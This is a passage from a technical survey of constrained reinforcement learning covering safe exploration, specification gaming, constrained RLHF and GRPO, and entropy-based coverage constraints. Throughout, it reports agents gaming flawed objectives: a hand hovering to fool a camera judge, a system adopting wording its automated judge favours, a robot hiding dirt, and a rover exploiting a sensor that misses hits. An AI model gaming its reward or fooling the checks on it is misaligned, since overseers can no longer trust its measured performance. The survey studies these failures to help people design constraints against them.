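Another source of safety knowledge is a model of how the environment responds. Sootla and colleagues note that classical control methods often assume a safe initial policy and partial knowledge of such a model. A shield relies on the same kind of knowledge. Without a model, the agent may first have to go through a period of limited risk. The method in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees zero violations with high probability, but only after an initial estimation phase, during which it bounds violations but does not rule them out.

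An agent can also learn to avoid unsafe actions from examples of past failures. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) starts from an existing policy and has an oracle, such as a person, label the trajectories that break the limit. The agent then learns to imitate the good trajectories and avoid the bad ones, even if nobody can write down the cost function. It still needs examples of bad trajectories, which must come from earlier mistakes or a simulator.

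Most benchmark work relies on simulation. Wagner and colleagues explicitly assume that training takes place where violations do no harm, and aim only for a safe final policy. *Sauté RL* likewise enforces its limit on the trained policy and does not prevent violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), reports that adjusting the initial safety budget during training can reduce these violations.

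The safety of a policy trained in a simulator depends on the simulator's accuracy, so an operator will want to test the policy on the real machine. Tests can't prove that it never fails. It takes about 3,000 episodes without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in a thousand, and a change in the surroundings can invalidate that result. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed.

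## Do constraints stop an agent from exploiting a badly written objective?

Every method so far takes the reward and the costs as given, but a designer can write them badly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title phrase as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *Reward hacking* is a common name for much the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, an agent in a boat race received rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones.

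The rover that drives into the nearest rock to escape its step penalty is also gaming its specification, and a limit on crashes stops it. The general argument for constraints is that if the designer measures a bad outcome separately from the reward and caps it, the agent can no longer benefit from that outcome, however flawed the reward is. This works only if the designer can identify and measure the bad outcome, and the agent can't cause the harm while keeping the measurement low.

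### Naming the bad outcome

Once someone has watched the arm flip the block, it is easy to add a constraint that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face. But Krakovna and colleagues note that the red block must also line up with the blue one, and that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions. They also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They write that the assumptions behind such failures are mostly details the designer never thought of. Constraints therefore work best against exploits that someone has already seen or foreseen.

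Sometimes people can recognise a harm but can't specify it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses this by learning both the cost function and the threshold from people's preferences. The designer doesn't have to specify the harm, but the learned cost may be wrong.

One might still hope that a few limits on known harms make the rest of a flawed reward safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a result that bears on this. They call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

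J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic. It therefore earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

If the robot must always clean the kitchen and makes a fixed yes-or-no choice about each of the other rooms, the conflict disappears, because a policy with a higher reward never leaves fewer rooms clean. But the conflict returns if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half of the days gives an average daily reward of 0.5 and leaves an average of 1.5 rooms clean, while cleaning the kitchen and the bedroom every day gives no reward but leaves two rooms clean.

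Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. Their result applies to any set of policies containing at least one policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all its policies identically or one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. A limit on expected cost leaves such a set if some policy's expected cost is strictly below the limit, because small shifts in the probabilities change that cost only slightly. Such a limit therefore can't make an imperfect reward unhackable. Imperfect but unhackable rewards do exist for finite sets of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds an exception for policies whose visitation distributions all lie on one line.

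This standard is very strict, so a constraint can still help a great deal even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. For example, a robot that maximises its reward under the kitchen rule cleans at least the attic and the kitchen, which is better than the attic alone. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard clearly too restrictive and argues that a definition should count only cases where the true reward ends up below some threshold. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they list constrained reinforcement learning among the promising alternatives to plain reward maximisation.

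### Measuring it, and fooling the measurement

In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a person judged through a camera whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. If the designer had used a constraint requiring the grasp to be judged successful in 90% of episodes, the same trick would have satisfied it.

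Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a similar case from a production system that finds defects and writes explanations for an automated judge to grade. A change to the system's prompt raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system began using wording that the judge was more likely to pass. A designer who required a pass rate of 75% would have accepted the new prompt, even though the system's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

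### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests the argument in a setting designed to meet all three conditions. A robot works on a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. It can move in four directions, vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and empty it into the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The intended goal is to get the dirt into the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The sensor excludes the bin cell, so it reads 20 at the start and at most 24.

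The robot can exploit the reward by covering dirt, or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it stood on, and it got a sensor reading of 24.0 and delivered nothing. The other used neither exploit, and it got 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average, so the sensor reading barely distinguished the two policies.

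Osei then trained two agents on a single fixed layout, in episodes of 40 steps. Both were rewarded by the change in the sensor reading, plus small extra rewards for approaching the dirt or the bin. The second agent also received a penalty of 2 whenever it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

| Final policy | Baseline | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
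| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

Osei calls the second agent constrained, but it has a fixed penalty weight and no threshold. The weight was easy to tune here because the value of the exploit is known. Covering a unit raises the sensor reading by 1, so any penalty above 1 outweighs the gain. Discounting weakens the penalty for carrying dirt at the end. The discount factor is 0.95, so if the robot picked up the dirt at least 14 steps before the end, the discounted penalty is below 1 and the robot still gains from the pickup.

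Osei also proves an identity. Each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot, so in every episode

rise in sensor reading = units delivered + number of penalised events.

If a designer stopped each episode after K penalised events, the rise in the reading could exceed the number of deliveries by at most K. This guarantee would hold in every episode, so it would be much stronger than a limit on expected cost. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap.

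The reported totals contain two discrepancies. The agent with the penalty made two deliveries and had one penalised event, and its reading rose by 3. It never covered dirt, so the event must have been a unit that it picked up and did not deliver, but Osei says the policy never abandoned a unit. For the baseline, Osei reports a rise of 2, which would give a final reading of 22 instead of 23.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because half of each training batch for the second agent came from recordings of an honest policy. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote these recordings, and deliveries then fell back towards the baseline. The penalty discouraged covering, but the robot apparently needed the recordings to keep delivering.

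The study shows that penalising a known exploit removes it in one layout. It doesn't test whether a designer would have found the exploits or could detect them outside a simulator. Osei knew both loopholes because they were built into the grid, and computed the penalty from the simulator's exact record. If a real robot could also push dirt under a sofa, the identity would fail, because the reading would rise without a delivery or a penalty.

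### When the cost is learned as well

Language models rarely have such a record. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training steers the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when training pushes these scores too far. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised against the second. Past some point, the gold-standard score can fall while the second model's score keeps rising.

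*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added constraints to this process. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They used the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to train a *cost model* to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

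The goal was for every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, the method limits the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. A limit on the average is looser here than for the rover, because these costs can be negative. One answer with a cost of 9 and nine answers with a cost of −1 average zero, so a model could offset a harmful answer by lowering the costs of answers that were already harmless.

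Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also found the final model more helpful. The model improved even though the cost model classified only about 85% of test answers correctly in the second and third rounds, down from 95.6% in the first.

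The crowdworkers' verdicts are good evidence that the model did not just learn to exploit errors in the cost model. They don't show that the constraint was responsible, because each round also added new prompts and new labels for the latest model's answers, so the researchers could correct any exploit. Dai and colleagues isolated the multiplier's effect better in a separate comparison, where they tried seven fixed weights on the cost, between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

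Later work mostly tries to enforce the limit more firmly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and tries to provide one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes that the Lagrangian guarantees hold only for an average over training, which is impractical for a large model, and instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost exceeds the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it generates text. However, enforcing a limit on the cost model's scores more firmly prevents harm only to the extent that those scores are accurate.

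### Capping the reward itself

A designer can also put the limit on the flawed reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was for using similar words to a reference reply, and the other was for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either score, the quality of the replies first rose and then fell. They call this turning point the *proxy point*. They measured quality by averaging several other automatic text measures, without human readers.

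They compared several ways of using the proxy points as thresholds. The two best methods kept the model as close as possible to its original version. One required each score to be at least its proxy point, and the other required each score to equal it. Both gave better replies than ordinary training with fixed weights, although each method had ten preliminary runs for choosing its weights or thresholds. Requiring equality worked slightly better by the end, perhaps because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point when there was only a lower limit. A third method maximised the scores under upper limits and did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

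The thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too high or too low made the replies worse, and the best pair differed from the two proxy points found by raising one score at a time. A designer needs some access to the true objective to find such thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried a search that periodically checked quality and adjusted the thresholds within a single run. It did well, though they caution that the range of usable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good pair.

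### How normalisation can cancel a constraint

A flaw in the training algorithm can also let the reward override a limit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result measures how much better or worse an answer is than the others in its group.

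Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added constraints to this method. Each cost is 1 if an answer breaks a rule and 0 if not, and each threshold is an acceptable rate of violations. The multipliers and the weight on the reward always add up to 1. The obvious procedure is to combine reward and costs into one score, using these weights, and then normalise the score. Measured against separately normalised signals, the reward's effective weight is then

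λ_R × σ_R / σ_S,

where λ_R is its intended weight, σ_R is the standard deviation of the reward within the group, and σ_S is that of the combined score.

Suppose a constraint is badly violated, so that its multiplier has risen to 0.95 and the reward's weight has fallen to 0.05. In some groups, every answer will break the rule, so the cost is the same for all of them and the combined score varies only with the reward. The score's standard deviation is then 0.05σ_R, and dividing by it cancels the small weight, which gives the reward an effective weight of exactly 1. The model therefore learns from this group as if there were no constraint.

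Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and each cost separately, then combine the results. In the same group, the reward then keeps its weight of 0.05. They acknowledge that this doesn't exactly reproduce the original constrained objective either. For example, the cost of a rare violation has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it magnifies that cost.

Both versions were tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path. The constraints required it to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The table gives results in percent on real test scenes. The overall score is zero for any scene with a serious violation.

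| Training | No collision caused | In drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3 | 78.9 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 89.7 | 80.0 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights, combined first | 89.1 | 62.5 | 87.6 | 96.8 | 44.5 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5 | 88.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 | 74.3 |
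| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 95.7 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Standard Lagrangian method (PPO) | 98.6 | 89.1 | 99.4 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

With equal fixed weights, the car made the most progress but left the drivable area in more than a third of scenes. Both constrained versions prevented most of these departures. When the signals were combined before normalisation, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum during training. The model still missed the target, and progress kept increasing. This would be expected if normalisation was restoring the reward's weight. On harder, synthetic scenes, the standard Lagrangian method scored better overall, 53.6 against 51.6.

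Every method kept the car in the drivable area in fewer than 99% of test scenes. Part of the shortfall may come from testing on scenes that differed from the training scenes. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model that meets a limit on its training data may not meet it on new data.

Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as one of the constraints. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 88.7% correctly when the signals were normalised separately and 73.1% when they were combined before normalisation. Combining them first also made its answers less than half as long, so the model had become briefer but less accurate. These experiments used rules that a program can check, so they show that a sound constraint can fail in training but don't test what happens when the cost is itself a flawed prediction.

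### Does a limit on a flawed measure invite gaming too?

A learned cost is a proxy for harm just as a learned reward is a proxy for quality, so an agent can game either. Defenders of constraints can reply that the pressure to game a constraint eases once the agent meets it. A higher reward is always better, so training keeps pushing the agent to exploit flaws in the reward, whereas a constraint only requires the cost to stay within a limit. When the cost is below that limit, the multiplier falls, and if it reaches zero, the agent gains nothing by lowering the measured cost further. Dai and colleagues report that their multiplier shrank once the model met the limit, which kept training from over-optimising harmlessness. A fixed penalty would have kept pushing the model to lower its measured cost, for instance by refusing more requests.

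This reply fails when the constraint *binds*, meaning that the best policy lies exactly at the limit because the agent could earn more by crossing it. The multiplier then stays above zero. In the earlier rover example, the fast route had a hit probability of 0.4 and a return of −0.10, the slow route had 0.05 and −0.20, and the multiplier hovered around 0.29. Suppose a third route has a return of −0.11 and the rover also hits a rock 40% of the time, but the sensor misses three hits out of four, so the recorded hit probability is 0.1. At a multiplier of 0.29, this route is worth about −0.14 after the penalty and the other two about −0.21, so the rover takes it. A fixed penalty of 0.29 would have led to the same choice.

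The multiplier then falls to about 0.03, and the rover mixes the fast route and the third one. The recorded rate is 0.2, exactly at the limit, but the true rate is 0.4. An operator who watched only the multiplier would conclude that the limit had become easy to meet.

Constraints are often binding, because designers usually limit things that the reward encourages. In a constrained Markov decision process, if the best policy satisfies a limit with room to spare, removing that limit would not change the best return. So the reply is strongest where the finished agent hardly needs the limit. It still has some merit during training, because an oversized penalty keeps pushing the agent after it reaches the required level, and a constraint does not.

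If the agent never meets the limit, the pressure is even greater. The multiplier keeps rising, as it did for the drivable area and does under a limit of zero, until training mainly optimises the cost. The pressure may also persist for a while after the agent meets the limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method of Moskovitz and colleagues with a learned reward model and found that the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints. The smooth function used to bound the multipliers made them slow to adjust, and simple cut-offs worked better.

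A slack constraint also does nothing about flaws in the main reward, which training continues to maximise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that reducing optimisation pressure does not fix an inherently unreliable reward signal. *IR³* (2026) tries to limit exploitation directly. It splits a learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects exploits, and one of its methods caps the second part with a multiplier. The cap does not limit exploits that the split wrongly places in the first part.

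The rover's operator could discover the third route by inspecting some of the returned rovers for dents. This check works because training never used it, so the rover has had no chance to learn to pass it. If the operator added the dent count as a new cost, the rover could start to exploit flaws in that cost too, and the operator would need another check.

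## How can an agent be required to explore widely?

A constraint can also make an agent explore by having it visit many states, including ones that bring no reward. Miryoosefi and colleagues require the visitation distribution *d*, the share of time that a policy spends in each state, to be close to uniform.

### Two measures of even coverage

One kind of constraint sets a lower limit on the entropy of the visits,

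H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s) ≥ h,

where the sum runs over all states. The other sets an upper limit on the distance from a target distribution *q*:

‖d − q‖ ≤ ε.

Suppose a robot patrols the four corners of a room, and at each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring corner. The target is to spend a quarter of the time in each corner. The table compares five ways of dividing its time. Logarithms are to base 2, so entropy is in bits.

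| Share of time in each corner | Entropy | Euclidean distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1.79 | 0.29 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1.58 | 0.29 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

The third and fourth policies are equally far from uniform, although one visits every corner and the other never enters the last one. Entropy separates them because it falls steeply as a state's share approaches zero. Hazan and colleagues also consider a measure that is stricter about neglected states,

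Σ q(s) log(q(s)/d(s)),

which is 0.19 bits for the third policy and infinite for the fourth. Any finite limit on it therefore forces the robot to visit every corner that has a share in the target.

Both kinds of constraint define convex sets. The distributions within a given distance of a target form a ball. The entropy of the average of two distributions is at least the average of their entropies. For example, shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the same shares in reverse order each have an entropy of 1.85 bits, and their average is uniform, with 2 bits.

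The visitation distributions that policies can achieve also form a convex set, because the only conditions on them are linear equations that make the visits to each state match the arrivals from other states and the starting position. If the environment is small and fully known, the designer can therefore find a suitable distribution by standard convex optimisation and compute the policy from it.

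Hazan and colleagues show that the entropy of an agent's state visits is not a concave function of its action probabilities, which makes learning harder when it adjusts those probabilities directly. Suppose an agent moves left or right twice, and can end up on the left, in the middle or on the right. One policy goes left first with probability 2/3. If it went left, it then picks either direction with equal probability, and if it went right, it goes right again. It reaches each end position a third of the time. Its mirror image does too. But averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that reaches the left, middle and right with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which has lower entropy. Picking one of the two policies at random for each run would have kept the end positions equally likely.

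### A reward that changes with the visits

As in the monitoring problem with two regions, no fixed reward can make even coverage the only best behaviour, because staying in the corner with the highest reward always earns at least as much as patrolling. Hazan and colleagues therefore recompute the reward as visits accumulate. Their algorithm keeps a mixed policy and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the share of visits that each state receives from the current mix.
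2. Reward each state by how much the entropy would rise if the state's share grew slightly. Up to a constant, this is −log d(s).
3. Train a policy on this reward with any ordinary algorithm.
4. Add the new policy to the mix with a small weight η, and scale the older weights by 1 − η.

If the robot's current shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are about 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3. The new policy therefore goes to the fourth corner and stays there. If we ignore the walk there and set η = 0.1, the shares become 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.19, and the entropy rises from 1.85 to 1.94 bits. The third corner then has the highest reward.

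A state with no visits would have an infinite reward, so the algorithm adds a small constant inside the logarithm. Hazan and colleagues prove that the mix comes as close as desired to the maximum entropy, but their bound on the number of rounds is very loose. Even for four states, it guarantees a result within 0.14 bits of the maximum only after about 790,000 rounds.

If coverage is the only requirement, a designer could stop this algorithm once the entropy reaches the required level. Miryoosefi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach extends to other convex constraints, such as a crash limit alongside coverage. Their own algorithm, ApproPO, handles such combinations and also changes the reward in every round.

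Estimating the visits again after every change of policy takes a lot of simulation. Adamczyk and Kamoski avoid it with a method called EVE. They want a policy that is optimal for the reward −log d(s, a), where *d* is the visitation distribution of that same policy over state-action pairs. Instead of alternating between policy and reward, EVE solves for both at once. It gives each state-action pair a score *q* and, in the simplest case, repeats the update

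q(s, a) ← ½ log E[e^q(next)] − ½ log Σ P(s, a | previous) e^(−q(previous)).

The first term raises the score of pairs that lead to high-scoring pairs. The second lowers the score of pairs that are easy to reach, since the agent would visit those often anyway. The expectation and the probabilities P depend on a reference policy, which EVE replaces with its latest result before repeating the calculation.

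The main experiment used a small grid where stepping off a cliff returns the agent to the start. EVE came close to the highest conceivable entropy and needed far fewer updates than Hazan and colleagues' algorithm and several other methods that estimate visits by running the policy. But EVE had the complete table of transitions, and its theory covers only environments without randomness. In its present form, it could not be used for the rover, because the rover sometimes slips, although Adamczyk and Kamoski point to an extension for random environments.

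### What counts as a place

Uniform coverage depends on how the designer divides up the world. If the robot's map splits the first corner into four smaller cells, there are seven states, and uniform coverage requires spending 57% of the time in that corner instead of 25%. A target distribution can correct this by giving each small cell a share of 1/16. Plain entropy weights all states equally, so the designer would have to redraw the map instead.

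*Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) notes that counting visited states directly is impractical in continuous spaces. One alternative is to estimate entropy from how far apart the visited states are. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) does this with 50,500 visited states per training run, using each state's distance to its fourth-nearest neighbour. It first rescales every coordinate to a common spread, since otherwise a coordinate measured in millimetres would outweigh one measured in metres. However, rescaling also makes an irrelevant reading count as much as the robot's position.

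A designer can leave irrelevant coordinates out when measuring coverage. In *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*, Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) measured the coverage of simulated robot arms only by where the fingertip went, ignoring which of the many possible joint positions put it there.

Requiring random actions is much easier than requiring varied states. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) combines a lower limit on the entropy of the agent's actions with a limit on safety costs, and adjusts a separate weight for each limit. But random actions often cancel out. A robot that steps left or right by a coin flip is typically only about ten cells from its starting point after 100 steps. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, which mainly studies how random a policy's actions are, found no consistent improvement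 in the entropy of visited states over a standard algorithm.

The designer must also decide whether the agent should visit states evenly or just visit all of them. On the grid worlds in *SUN* (2026), every exploration method reached every state, but their entropies differed substantially because some methods kept the agent in small regions most of the time. For finding a lost object, one visit to each place may be enough. For regular monitoring, it may be enough to spend a minimum share of time in each place, which separate lower limits can require without measuring evenness.

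### States that cannot or should not get an equal share

If the patrol robot can't reach the fourth corner, the best it can do is spend a third of its time in each of the others. Its distance from uniform is then 0.29, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.12. The designer may not know this in advance. Maximising entropy avoids the problem, because the agent covers what it can.

Some reachable states also limit how widely an agent can explore. The test grids in *SUN* include traps that the agent cannot leave and bottlenecks that it must pass through to reach other states. Suppose the four states are a hall and three rooms that open off it, and the robot has to move at every step. It will spend every second step in the hall, so it can do no better than the third row of the table.

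Discounting is another obstacle. With a discount factor of 0.99, visits from step 300 onwards make up only about 5% of the discounted total. If a quarter of the states are at least 300 steps from the start, no policy can give them a quarter of the discounted visits. Adamczyk and Kamoski reject discounting for exploration partly for this reason, and use long-run shares of visits instead.

A coverage constraint can force an agent to visit dangerous states. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) assumes that the environment has no such states. If the fourth corner of the room is at the top of a staircase, a minimum entropy of 1.8 bits forces the robot to spend at least 5% of its time there. No policy could satisfy both that minimum and a ban on the corner. Miryoosefi and colleagues left the rocks out of the rover's target distribution,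 which works when the designer knows where the dangers are.

When the dangers are unknown, safety constraints limit what an agent can discover. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines exploration as safe if the agent can still return with at least a chosen probability. In one of its grid worlds, an agent that had to be certain of returning avoided an area to the east, despite much higher exploration bonuses there. When the required probability was lowered, the agent entered the area. Such restrictions can be temporary. In another grid, the agent avoided a move as unsafe but allowed it after seeing more of the map.

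Requiring coverage can also lengthen the agent's routes, though this is hard to see on the rover's grid. Every route that only moves right and down takes 14 moves, and many such routes stay within the upper-right triangle. Without rocks, slips or discounting, a good mix of these shortest routes has a distance from uniform of about 0.09, which already meets the limit of 0.12. This may be why the rover's return hardly suffered. Stricter limits would lengthen the trips. A 14-move route visits 15 cells, so the starting cell gets 1/15 of the visits, while an equal share among the triangle's 36 cells would be 1/36. Trips would have to average 36 cells to bring the starting cell down to that share.

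### Even on average, or within each run

Suppose the patrol robot draws one of four policies at the start of each run, and each policy walks to a different corner and stays there. Ignoring the walk, the mixed policy spends a quarter of its time in each corner on average, so it has the maximum entropy of 2 bits and satisfies any limit on the distance from uniform. But in every run the robot watches only one corner. The algorithms of Hazan and colleagues and of Miryoosefi and colleagues can both return such a mixture, because the best policy in each round is to stay wherever the reward is currently highest.

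In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) distinguish the entropy of the average visits, H(E[d_run]), from the average entropy of a run, E[H(d_run)], where d_run holds the shares of visits in a single run. The average entropy of a run is never larger than the entropy of the average visits, and it is zero for the lottery over corners.

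In the main example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough steps to visit every state once. Memory brings no advantage when visits are averaged over many runs. An agent that picks each room by a fair coin flip, returning to the middle in between, covers both rooms equally on average, but in half of its runs it explores the same room twice. An agent that remembers where it has been can explore one room and then the other, so it visits every state in every run without any randomness.

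This gap is particular to requirements like coverage. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for an ordinary reward, the average return over runs equals the return computed from the average visits. The same holds for a limit on expected cost, but not for entropy or for the distance to an expert's visits. They also prove that a designer who optimises the average when only *n* runs will take place loses at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. If the patrol robot's visits are pooled over runs of the lottery, their expected entropy is 0 bits for one run, 0.75 for two and 1.32 for four. The average is therefore a reasonable target for a large fleet or for data pooled from many episodes, but a poor one for a robot with a single mission.

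In principle, a designer can turn coverage within a run into an ordinary constraint. The measurement is zero until the last step, when it equals the entropy of that run's visits, and its expected value must exceed a threshold. The state must then include how often the agent has visited each place so far. Four corners and 20 steps give 1,771 possible sets of visit counts, but the rover's 64 cells and 300 steps give far too many to list. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do this efficiently in general unless P equals NP. How much memory the agent needs depends on the environment. In a three-state version of the two rooms, remembering the last two states is enough, but in another small example, the agent does worse unless it remembers the whole run.

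Jain and colleagues train an agent to approximate such a policy. The agent records its visits, and a neural network predicts its future visits for each possible action. The agent adds the two and takes the action whose sum has the highest entropy. Suppose the patrol robot has visited three corners once each and has one step left. It goes to the fourth corner, because that would give an entropy of 2 bits, while staying put would give 1.5.

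On single runs in small grids and chains, this method's entropy was 20% to 50% higher than that of Hazan and colleagues' algorithm. In two grids divided into rooms, the older algorithm reached only 50% to 60% of the states in a run, while the new method reached all of them. On two simulated robot arms, the new method covered close to 90% of the fingertip locations, compared with about 50% and 40% for the older algorithm. The comparison favours the new method because the older algorithm was designed for the average over runs, but it shows how much coverage a designer can lose by optimising the average when single runs matter.

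In very long runs, a policy without memory can also cover every state, provided that it keeps moving between them all, but it loses time travelling. Cheung (2019), in *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, studies an agent that should divide its time equally among several places, where time spent travelling between them is wasted. If the agent has a fixed probability of leaving a place at each step, it wastes a fixed share of its time however long the run lasts, unless that probability is zero and it never leaves.

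A better agent stays longer in each place as the run goes on. Over 10,000 steps, moving between places 1,000 times would waste at least a tenth of the time. With ten moves, the agent would stay about 1,000 steps in each place, so its visits would often be unbalanced by about a tenth partway through the run. About 100 moves would keep both losses near 1%. Cheung's algorithm makes this kind of trade-off by delaying changes to the reward until the imbalance is large enough to justify a move.

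### Coverage without information

Agents usually explore to find something out, and visiting states evenly does not guarantee that they will. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with a start state and two end states that the agent can never leave. The agent is in one of two possible worlds and does not know which. The action TEST leads to the first end state in one world and to the second in the other, so its result identifies the world. The action RANDOM leads to either end state with equal probability in both worlds, so its result gives no information about which world it is.

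With a discount factor of 0.9, the start state gets a tenth of the discounted visits. If the agent always chooses TEST, the other nine tenths go to a single end state, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it always chooses RANDOM, they are split evenly between two end states on average, and the entropy is 1.37 bits. The policy with the highest entropy therefore never tests, and an agent that follows it can only guess which world it is in, however long it observes. An entropy constraint has a weaker form of the same effect. For example, a lower limit of 1 bit would forbid the agent from choosing TEST in more than about 71% of runs.

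RANDOM has the higher entropy only because the calculation averages over runs. Each run visits the start and one end state, so the entropy within a run is 0.47 bits whichever action the agent takes. Measuring coverage within runs would remove the incentive to avoid the test without giving the agent a reason to take it.

The example concerns what the finished policy finds out in a single run. Viteri and colleagues note that a learning algorithm that can restart the environment may try TEST during training and learn which world it is in, even if the policy it returns never tests.

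A designer who wants an agent to gather information can reward it according to how much each observation changes its beliefs about which world it is in. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of possible worlds with prior probabilities, a policy that is strictly more informative in their sense always has a higher total expected information gain. But the designer has to supply the list and the probabilities, whereas rewarding entropy requires only a record of visits. Adamczyk and Kamoski acknowledge that EVE is poorly suited to "noisy TV" problems, in which a source of endless random images keeps producing new states that teach the agent nothing.

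### Exploring during training or afterwards

Miryoosefi and colleagues introduce diversity as a way to enable exploration. An agent often needs to explore only during training, to discover where the rewards are, and should then go straight to them. But the diversity constraint applies to the policy that training returns, so the agent has to keep spreading its visits after it has nothing left to discover.

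Suppose only one corner of the room gives a reward, which is 1 per step. An unconstrained robot that has found this corner stays there and earns 1 per step. If the entropy must be at least 1.79 bits, the robot can spend at most half its time there and earns 0.5 per step. If it must match a uniform target exactly, it earns 0.25 per step.

The constraint does have some effect on training, because the learner has to check whether a policy meets it. The learner can do this by running the policy, which takes the agent to the states in question, or by estimating the policy's visits in some other way. But the constraint does not determine how early in training the agent reaches those states, or whether the learner uses a reward it finds.

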